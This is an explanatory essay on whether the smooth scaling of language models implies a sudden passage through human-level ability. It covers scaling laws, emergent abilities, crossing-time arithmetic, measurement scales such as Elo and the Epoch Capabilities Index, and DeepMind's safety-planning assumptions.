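# Does the smooth scaling of language models imply a sudden passage through human level?

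## The argument and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have grown more capable with each generation since 2018, and regularly enough that researchers extrapolate the trend. Because the improvement has been steady, some observers expect models to pass human ability quickly, without pausing there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a popular version of this view in a 2015 TED talk. He placed the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, and compared AI progress to a train that "doesn't stop at humanville station" and would more likely "swoosh right by".

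That remark contains two claims, that progress in language models will not slow at human level and that models will pass through that level quickly. The second does not follow from the first, because a train that doesn't brake can still take a long time to pass a long platform. The time also depends on how wide the range of human ability is, and the evidence about that width is different from the evidence about whether progress will slow.

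### What a language model is, and what improves

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next (a token is a word or part of one). It writes by choosing a likely token, appending it and predicting again. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set in training rather than by hand. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss.

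Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes how a language model's output changes as its loss falls. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The loss falls to about 5 once the program has learned how common the letters and the space are, and to between 3 and 4 once it has learned spelling and punctuation. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2, and short passages sound human between 1 and 2. People guessing characters in the same way reach about 0.7, though Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate, which the essay also cites, ranged from 0.6 to 1.3.

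Developers lower the loss by adding computation (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), data, and research effort, which yields better algorithms. Since a better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations, researchers often multiply the computation by the gain from algorithms and call the product effective compute. A model generation is a new model that its developer has trained with more of these inputs than the last. GPT-3, for example, was 117 times the size of GPT-2. After training a model to predict text, developers now train it further on particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a newer source of gains, the extra computation that a finished model uses while it works on an answer.

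To find out what a model can do, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most claims about "human level" come from comparing a model's score with the scores of people who took the same test.

### The inference, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The capability of language models has risen smoothly as developers have added inputs.
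2. Nothing in the process that produces these gains refers to human ability.
3. So the trend will cross human level without slowing there.
4. The human range, the distance between a weak human performer and the best one, is narrow.
5. So the crossing will be sudden.

A good deal of evidence suggests that progress has been smooth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports six years of predictable improvement with computation and data, and calls the trend "steady rather than sudden". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His company sells such models, so the measurements should count for more than his word. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also grants that the trend may stop, perhaps soon, and cites a projection that training will use up the public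 stock of human text between 2026 and 2032.

The second premise looks plausible given how models are trained. Training reduces a model's error by the same arithmetic at 3 bits per character as at 0.8, and the human figure of about 0.7 has no special role in that arithmetic. But people wrote the training text, so human ability may still affect training through the data.

If both premises hold, they support at most "no break at human level", and even that takes a generous reading. A smooth curve can still flatten gradually. A shortage of data or chips could also happen to slow progress while models are within the human range, for reasons unrelated to human ability.

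The first three steps cannot establish how long the passage through human level would take, because they concern only machines and how they are made. Whether the passage is sudden also depends on how far apart people are on the scale along which the machines are moving, which the argument addresses only in its fourth premise.

### Whose level is human level

"Human level" can mean the level of an untrained person, a professional or the best person in the world, and the choice often decides whether a claim is true. A chess program that beats a casual player may lose every game to a grandmaster. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers too often compare models with whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, they report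 an average of about 70% for experts in the relevant field and 85–88% for leading models. Those models had therefore passed the average professional on that test, but not necessarily the best one.

To address this, Romero and colleagues grade a question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If *p* is that share, the question's level is −log(*p*) to some base. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. This makes "human level" a position in a distribution, which is an improvement. But nobody has tested the world's population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took the tests.

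The AI laboratory Google DeepMind plans its safety work around a demanding version of "human level". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes preparations for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its discussion of a possible ceiling on AI instead uses the most capable human at the task in question. Both usages are reasonable, but a forecast must keep to one of them throughout to be useful.

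### Crossing time

Take the date on which AI reaches the bottom of the human range on some task and the date on which it reaches the top. The time between them is the crossing time, and

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress,

where the rate is the average over the crossing. Read this way the equation cannot fail, any more than a journey can last something other than its distance divided by its average speed. Moving to a different scale changes the width and the rate together and leaves both dates where they were.

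How quickly models pass through human level depends heavily on the width of the human range, as an invented example shows. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on some scale of skill and have just reached 300. In proofreading, a weak human performer scores 300 and the best scores 304, so models cross the range in 0.4 years, or about five months. In negotiating contracts, a weak performer also scores 300 but the best scores 600, so the crossing takes thirty years. Models improve at the same constant rate in both cases, but proofreaders would call the change sudden, while a contract negotiator could work a whole career before models finished crossing the range.

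*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the same division to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This distance is measured in the share of tasks AI could automate, so it differs from the human range, but the method is the same. Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times the effective compute of the first, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In his simplest model, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year on average, so the transition would take eight years (4 ÷ 0.5).

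Davidson said the inputs to that calculation were uncertain. He thought the distance could plausibly be anywhere from about one to about eight orders of magnitude, which would take two to sixteen years at the same average speed. His fuller model, in which AI gradually takes over part of the research, lowered his best guess to about five years, and the median of his simulations was three. All of these estimates describe a continuous process. A review on Astral Codex Ten compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down.

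### Smooth in inputs, smooth in time

The rate in the equation is a rate per year, whereas the smooth trend in the first premise is a trend against inputs. Two factors connect them:

progress per year = progress per unit of input × growth of inputs per year.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. Computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten and warn that every factor is uncertain. This rate of one order of magnitude a year is twice Davidson's average and would cut his eight years to four.

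In the invented example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and models gain 10 points a year, they gain 10 points per tenfold increase. If AI systems then take over much of AI research and effective compute grows a thousandfold a year as a result, models gain 30 points a year and cross the range for contract negotiation in ten years instead of thirty. A plot of skill against time would turn sharply upward, while a plot of skill against inputs would continue along the same straight line, with the dots arriving faster.

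Conversely, if money, chips or text ran short, progress would slow over time, but the trend plotted against inputs would not change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the computation used in the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. That is slightly more than two tenfold increases, not counting any gains from better algorithms.

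Progress per unit of input is the less certain factor. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each further gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute, in which case exponential growth in inputs produces only linear progress, or whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute and therefore exponentially. They also allow for anything in between, so a forecaster can't work out the rate of progress from the growth of inputs alone.

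### What DeepMind assumes

In the safety plan that DeepMind released in April 2025, Shah and colleagues adopt something close to the first three steps of the inference but do not conclude that the passage through human level will be sudden. Two of the plan's five background assumptions are relevant to this question.

One assumption is that there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI capabilities will keep advancing after they match those of the most capable human at a task. Shah and colleagues defend this with three claims.

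- **AI has already surpassed people at several tasks.** In chess the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882 by Magnus Carlsen, a gap that implies an expected score of 98.8% for the machine. They add Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the prediction of protein structures.
- **AI systems are becoming more general,** so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. Their best example was o1, an OpenAI model of 2024 that placed among the top 500 students in the United States in a mathematics olympiad qualifier.
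- **They observe no principled argument for a ceiling.** They looked for a reason why progress should cease at the level of the best humans, and did not find one.

The game-playing systems prove that human ability is no limit in principle. But they are specialists, and the strongest learned to play Go without human games to copy, so their success is weak evidence about a program that starts by imitating human text. Later results have supported the evidence for growing generality. Shah and colleagues conceded in 2025 that general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. A year later, Genewein and colleagues could list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the results of the most expensive AI runs.

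The last claim is the weakest of the three, and Shah and colleagues are open about that. They call their main evidence for it "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that there may be a good argument for a ceiling that they have not come across. But they add that many superhuman systems work by methods unlike human ones, and that capability has so far tracked computation closely. The absence of a ceiling is also compatible with a severe slowdown, since progress that fell to a tenth of its former pace at human level would not have ceased.

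The other assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume the same about calendar time, where they see a significant chance of a large jump if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. This would not violate the assumption, because the research effort going into AI would have surged as well. A footnote adds that a drastic enough acceleration in capabilities relative to the inputs would also count as a jump.

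### Three expectations

On a graph of capability against inputs, there are three things that could happen as models enter the human range.

The line could flatten, as one would expect if models learn mainly by imitating people and run short of things to imitate. Genewein and colleagues take a plateau near human level seriously enough to open with it. But a slowdown need not make the crossing long. If the pace in the invented example halved, models would still get through the proofreaders' range in under ten months.

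The trend could also continue at the same slope below, inside and above the human range, as in the third step of the inference. The width of that range then determines whether the crossing takes five months or thirty years.

Or there could be a jump, a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same increase in inputs. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Shah and colleagues quote, guessed that no machine would be really useful until it was near some critical size, and expected "a very short transition period" from having no very good machine to having a great many. People who expect a jump today can point to emergent abilities, tasks on which smaller models perform near chance and larger ones perform well above it. A jump is the only case in which the width of the human range might hardly matter, because a large enough gain would cross even a wide range in one model generation.

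## How a smooth fall in training loss becomes smooth or abrupt gains on tasks

Emergent abilities are the main evidence for a jump, yet they have appeared in families of models whose loss fell smoothly as the models grew. This is possible because the loss is an average over every token in a large, varied body of text, while a benchmark counts successes on one kind of task. A small, steady fall in the average can accompany either a gradual or an abrupt rise in those successes.

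### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a simple curve as they added parameters, data and computation. Researchers call a fitted curve of this kind a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common version:

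L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The term a/N^α is the error from having too few parameters, and b/D^β is the error from having too little text. Researchers train models at several scales, measure their losses and choose the five constants (e, a, b, α and β) that fit best. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations.

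Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022, with e = 1.69, a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. These losses are in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so they are not comparable with figures in bits per character. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The part of the loss that training can remove falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

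Using ten times the parameters on the same text would lower the loss only to 1.89, and adding even more would never bring it below 1.85. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares parameters, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which too little of one limits the result.

Hoffmann's fit also corrected Kaplan's, which implied that developers should put most of any additional computation into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, which meant that GPT-3 and similar models had too many parameters for the text they learned from. The need for such a correction within two years shows that these laws are summaries of experiments, most reliable near the scales tested.

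The formula has no term for any task. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example of how little a task can affect the average loss. One model picks "he" or "she" at random when a sentence refers back to a woman called Janelle, and another always picks "she". Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Ganguli and colleagues argue that performance on a specific task can change quickly while the average loss changes slowly, because the task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for the season.

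### Why a task of many steps can switch on

Small gains in accuracy on each step can produce large gains on a long task. If a task has *k* steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the model completes the task with probability p^k. For a task of 50 steps, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 0.5% to 61%. Raising *p* to 0.999 brings the success rate to 95%.

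Setting p^k equal to one half and solving for *k* gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

k = ln 0.5 / ln p

That comes to about 7 steps at 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Once errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model manage tasks about ten times as long.

The table follows an invented series of models in which each generation halves the error rate of the last.

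| Error rate per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | below 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 20% | below 0.01% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 0.63% | 73% | 111 |
| 0.31% | 86% | 221 |

Someone who tested these models only on the 50-step task would see little progress for three generations, then a rise from 8% to 73% over the next few, even though every generation brought the same proportional improvement. The early scores would also give little warning of the rise, since a benchmark with a few hundred questions could not distinguish the first model from the second.

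Real steps are not independent, and this can greatly change how often a model completes a task. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on average because it handles half of its tasks perfectly and gets 80% of the steps right on the others. It then completes about 50% of 50-step tasks, roughly a hundred times the rate expected if steps were independent. Models can also do worse than p^k. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models long runs of simple steps and found that the error rate per step rose as a run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect.

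The simple formula still seems to be a fair first approximation. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted AI agents' results on software tasks fairly well. Independent steps would produce that pattern, but his analysis pools many tasks, so it doesn't show whether errors on any single task are independent.

The same arithmetic came up in an early argument about whether larger models would gain abilities suddenly. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* argued that they would not, and a commenter called janus used a chain of 100 tokens to argue that they would. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, and that its quality improves gradually. A slightly odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph,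 and even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. So the abrupt phase occurs only when a task punishes single errors and the models' error rates happen to pass through the critical region.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli and colleagues collected three cases of abrupt gains from earlier publications. The clearest is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

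The second case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, while the full version with 280 billion scored 60%. The last case comes from Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion.

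Of these cases, only the addition result looks like a sudden jump. Gopher's 30-point gain is between models that differ in size by more than 46-fold, and Ganguli and colleagues give no score for sizes in between, so the gain could have been gradual. The programs improved faster than before, but most still failed.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called such results "emergent abilities", a name that suggests a model acquires an ability when it reaches a particular size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued instead in 2023 that the sudden gains usually come from the choice of measure. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, rather than by the share of answers that were exactly correct, much of the abruptness disappeared. They also made gains look sudden in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported this effect, by scoring them with an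 all-or-nothing measure.

If an answer has three digits, all must be right and errors are independent, then the addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to roughly 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it no longer looks abrupt. Scores also depend on how the question is written. GPT-3 processes numbers in irregular chunks of digits, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that putting commas in long numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition.

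The abrupt result still matters even when another measure shows smooth progress. An invoice with 93% of its digits right is still a wrong invoice. Shah and colleagues report that leaps from chance to over 90% are rare, but they concede that people often care about the measure on which progress looks abrupt. Their assumption of approximate continuity rules out breaks as large as a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, and a sudden gain in addition is far smaller than that.

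#### More models, smoother curves

Having too few data points can also make a gradual gain look abrupt. Most developers release only three to five sizes of a model, so the whole rise may happen between two of them. Ruan and colleagues got more data points by combining many families of models, which is difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation.

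They gathered benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying scores that would account for the rest. One such score, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation among models, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The team could then place all the models on one scale of capability and predict harder tasks from it, using

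σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

where E is the error rate on the harder task, S stands for the underlying scores, and β and α are fitted constants. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top, and σ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With this many models, some supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid. The team could predict them from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model Meta released in 2023. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Predicting the results of models that already exist is easier than forecasting, but the team also published its fitted curves in advance so that they could be checked against later models.

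The result suggests that these abilities could have been predicted, but it does not show that they came slowly. A sigmoid can be very steep in the middle, so even if performance follows the smooth curve a forecaster expects, models could go from almost always failing a task to routinely succeeding at it within one generation.

#### The same training, different results

Neither explanation accounts for every case. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) cite Schaeffer's finding that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed abrupt whatever the measure. They propose that this abruptness comes from chance in training. A number called the seed determines each training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its text. Because large models are expensive, researchers usually train only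 one of each size and don't find out how the results would differ with another seed.

Zhao and colleagues used small models so that they could train hundreds of them. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would have seen roughly that jump.

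A strict measure could have created the two groups, but they remained when the team repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The split also appeared abruptly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (parallel units that relate tokens to one another). No run succeeded below that size. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so the visible jump came after the ability had become learnable.

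To test larger models with less compute, they made 80 copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the upper layer of each, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The loss on MMLU answers showed the same split, but the overall training loss varied smoothly across copies.

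Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the successful copies had mostly learned to answer in the required format and had regained only a little of the knowledge they lost in the reset. The addition models were tiny, and nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times to find out whether some of its runs would also gain an ability while others didn't. If so, a developer's next model might, partly by luck, gain an ability that the previous one lacked, and a second training run of the previous model might have gained it too.

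### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

The invented models in the table also show why overall progress looks smoother than progress on any single task. If they are given four tasks, of 1, 5, 50 and 500 steps, their average score climbs from 17% to 76% over the eight generations, with each generation adding between 7 and 11 points. The average rises steadily because scores on the tasks take off at different times. The 5-step score takes off early and the 50-step score several generations later, while the 500-step score has barely started to rise by the last generation.

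Real benchmarks behave in much the same way. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted sigmoids to the average scores on MMLU and on a difficult selection of BIG-Bench tasks. For models with ten times the computation, its predictions of these scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. In the same year, Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the computation. Individual tasks were again noisier.

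An error of 18 points can hide the difference between a model that fails most of the time and one that usually succeeds. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this error, but a radiologist or a translator cannot use a forecast of the average to predict when models will do their particular job.

Epoch AI also found that its method needs a task on which models have already made some progress. While all models score near zero, many curves fit the data equally well but differ in when the steep part begins. The tasks that current models cannot do at all are therefore the hardest to forecast, and they are often the ones that matter most to someone who wants to know when models will reach a professional's level.

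The analysis projected that the average BIG-Bench score would pass 80%, its mark for human performance, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the range covers less than a year of progress.

### Extending GPT-3's lines to human level

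When GPT-3 came out in 2020, its regular gains tempted people to extrapolate. *The Scaling Hypothesis* extrapolated the loss, which it put at about 3.3 for GPT-2 and about 1.73 for GPT-3, and projected 1.24 for a model with up to a thousand times more computation. Gwern wrote that he didn't know which abilities such a model would have and that, as far as he was aware, nobody else did either.

The comparison also makes GPT-3's advance look larger than it was. The figure for GPT-2 is in bits and the one for GPT-3 appears to be in nats, so the loss did not halve. On the text that OpenAI used to test GPT-3, a model of about GPT-2's size had a loss of 2.2, and GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was about a fifth lower. What the model could do changed visibly with that drop, which is another sign that the size of a change in loss is a poor guide to its effects.

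Lukas Finnveden attempted the harder step from loss to tasks later that year, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had published benchmark results for eight sizes of GPT-3. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each score so that chance was zero and the likely maximum was one, and plotted the results against loss. Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, which asked whether one statement contradicts another.

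Finnveden then used Kaplan's scaling law to estimate how much computation would lower the loss enough for near-perfect scores. He estimated that it would take at least three orders of magnitude more than existing models had used, and more likely five or six, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better algorithms might reduce this by a factor of ten. None of the benchmarks tested the limits of human ability, so he did not take a perfect score as evidence of superhuman skill. His best guess was that a model that beat them all would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

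GPT-4 provided a test of the extrapolation in 2023, though OpenAI published comparable scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. By then the extrapolation also used Hoffmann's scaling law and results from PaLM, a large Google model. If GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, it used about sixty times as much computation as GPT-3's, and its average score matched the trend. It scored higher than predicted on grade-school science questions, but lower on working out what a pronoun refers to and on reading-comprehension questions that require arithmetic.

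The trend in the average held for nearly two orders of magnitude, as far as four benchmarks can show. The estimate of how much computation it would take to reach the top held up less well. Hoffmann's law lowered it before anyone had tested a new model, because it showed how to get a lower loss from the same computation. Finnveden's caution about what a high score would mean proved sound, since GPT-4 came close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks but still couldn't do most office jobs.

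#### Better, or only more reliable?

In an essay, nostalgebraist objects that scaling up mostly makes models more reliable at things small models can already do some of the time, and adds nothing fundamentally new. On this view, a model reduces its average loss most by improving where it is worst, so it tends to become passable at everything before it excels at anything. An ability should therefore improve gradually, for example from working 10% of the time to 11%.

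The essay also argues that benchmark scores exaggerate the effect of size. A researcher usually shows the model a few solved examples and lets it continue the pattern, so the score depends on both the model's ability to do the task and its ability to guess what the researcher wants. Larger models are better at both. Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples and 76% when the request looked like code documentation. On many language tests, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller that had been trained specifically for each task.

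The essay's account of the mechanism is largely persuasive, but it does not follow that larger models would be useful and "banal". Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99.9% only makes an existing ability more reliable, but it takes a 50-step task from almost certain failure to 95% success. An employer who needs the whole task done would reasonably call that a new ability. The essay also predicted that little would come of larger models' abstract reasoning. The mathematical manuscripts that AI systems have since produced count against this prediction, but those systems relied partly on further training and extra computation when answering, so the manuscripts are weaker evidence of what larger text predictors could have done alone.

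Nostalgebraist also had doubts. Before publication, they added a note about early BIG-Bench results, in which performance improved gradually on two of four example tasks and began to rise sharply on the other two at around 100 billion parameters. In another note, they write that the essay no longer fully reflects their views.

A more basic criticism is that no law supports extending these lines. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token, but users care about what it can do, and past gains in ability don't guarantee that the next tenfold increase in computation will bring more. Trends in technology can also end without any sign in the earlier data. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s, when manufacturers found that further increases were not worthwhile. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because airlines preferred to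 save fuel.

The work on benchmark averages answers part of this, since it found that task scores, like loss, vary regularly with computation. But those relations are looser than the scaling laws and come from a narrower range of models. They also depend on how developers built models at the time. If a developer raises scores by letting a trained model reason for longer, a curve fitted to training computation alone will not predict the gain, and continued progress will not confirm that the curve was right.

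## Why the same trend looks gradual on one scale and sudden on another

Two people can accept the same measurements of AI progress and still disagree about whether it is gradual, because they plot the numbers on different scales. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) compares two graphs that commentators often use to sum up the field, one a shallow straight line and the other a steep upward curve. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis.

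### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 9 to 10. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles every year climbs more and more steeply on a linear vertical axis but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one.

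The horizontal axis matters just as much. The invented models from earlier gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so their scores form a straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis. On a linear one, the first 10 points come between 1 and 10 units of compute and the next 10 between 10 and 100, so the curve seems to flatten almost from the start.

The line is straight against time only while effective compute grows exponentially. Suppose compute has been growing tenfold a year, raising scores by 10 points a year, and the developer then starts adding only 1 unit of compute a year, going from 1 unit to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The yearly gains drop to 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0 points. If models happened to be near human level when this began, human level would look like a ceiling.

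*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from 2026, predicts a slowdown of roughly this kind in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been putting a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, but that share can't keep multiplying once it is large.

### What a change of scale cannot hide

Suppose capability follows a curve f(t) over time. Changing the scale replaces each score with g(f(t)), where g is an increasing function, such as the logarithm, so that better models still score higher.

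If g is also continuous, it can neither remove a jump from f nor create one where f has none. When f jumps from one value to a higher one, g maps them to two different values, so the jump remains, though it may look bigger or smaller.

A kink survives rescaling by g if g is smooth and its slope is not zero at that point. By the chain rule, the slope of the new curve is the old slope multiplied by the slope of g. That multiplier is the same just before and just after the kink, so the ratio between the two slopes does not change. If progress abruptly fell to a tenth of its former pace at human level, it would do so on every such scale.

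Acceleration is different. Applying the chain rule again gives

(g(f))″ = g′ · f″ + g″ · (f′)²

The second term depends on the scale's curvature, and it can cancel or outweigh the first. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years are speeding up. Their logarithms to base 2 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which rise steadily, and the square roots of those logarithms are 0, 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, which rise more and more slowly. A sharp slowdown at human level would therefore show on any reasonable plot, but anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up, or gradually slowing down, must also say on which scale and why that scale is the right one.

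Real scales don't always meet these conditions. Once models get almost everything right, a percentage score can barely rise, however much they improve. Human experts also score near the top on many benchmarks, so the curve flattens close to human level because the test has no harder questions. A scale built from two sets of tasks can also have a kink where they join, even when progress is steady. Lewis suspects that such a kink explains one apparent acceleration in 2024.

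### Steady ratings and sudden defeats

In chess, the unit of skill has a definite meaning. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the chance that player A beats player B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the two ratings. (With draws, the formula gives the expected score, counting a draw as half a win.) A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, whether the players are beginners or masters.

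Suppose a program gains 100 rating points a year and keeps playing the same human, whose rating never changes. When the program is 800 points behind, it scores 1%. Four years later it is 400 points behind and scores 9%. After another four years the two are level, and four years after that the program scores 91%. The same 100-point gain raises its score by less than one percentage point in the first year and by 14 in the year around equality. The program's rating rises in a straight line, but its score against this opponent follows an S-shaped curve, so the human might reasonably call the change sudden.

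Elo works well for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning. But even in chess, Lewis points out, the best programs would never lose to a person, yet few would call them infinitely better. Outside games, winning is a poorer measure of ability. A model that beats another on a coding test 999 times in a thousand is not a thousand times better at programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

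Epoch AI uses almost the same formula for language models, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It needs to combine many of them because a single benchmark usually lasts only one to three years before the leading models approach the top score. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, which becomes its ECI, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is high if a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The function σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as before. Epoch AI fits C_m, D_b and α_b for all models and benchmarks at once to the published scores. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. By mid-2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

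The ECI's zero and unit are conventions. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that it scored 150. ECI scores are easier to interpret when converted back into test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126. It solved 92% of a set of grade-school math problems but 1% of a mock contest for strong high-school students. GPT-5 solved 87% of the mock contest, so a rise of about 24 points took models from failing nearly every contest problem to solving most of them, much as steady rating gains took the chess program from losing to winning.

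The claim that each point on the index represents the same gain depends on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis cites a check in which straight lines with a floor and a ceiling fitted the data equally well. The choice of shape hardly affects the broad trend, but it can change the size of a small gap between two models.

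### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. Models usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works.

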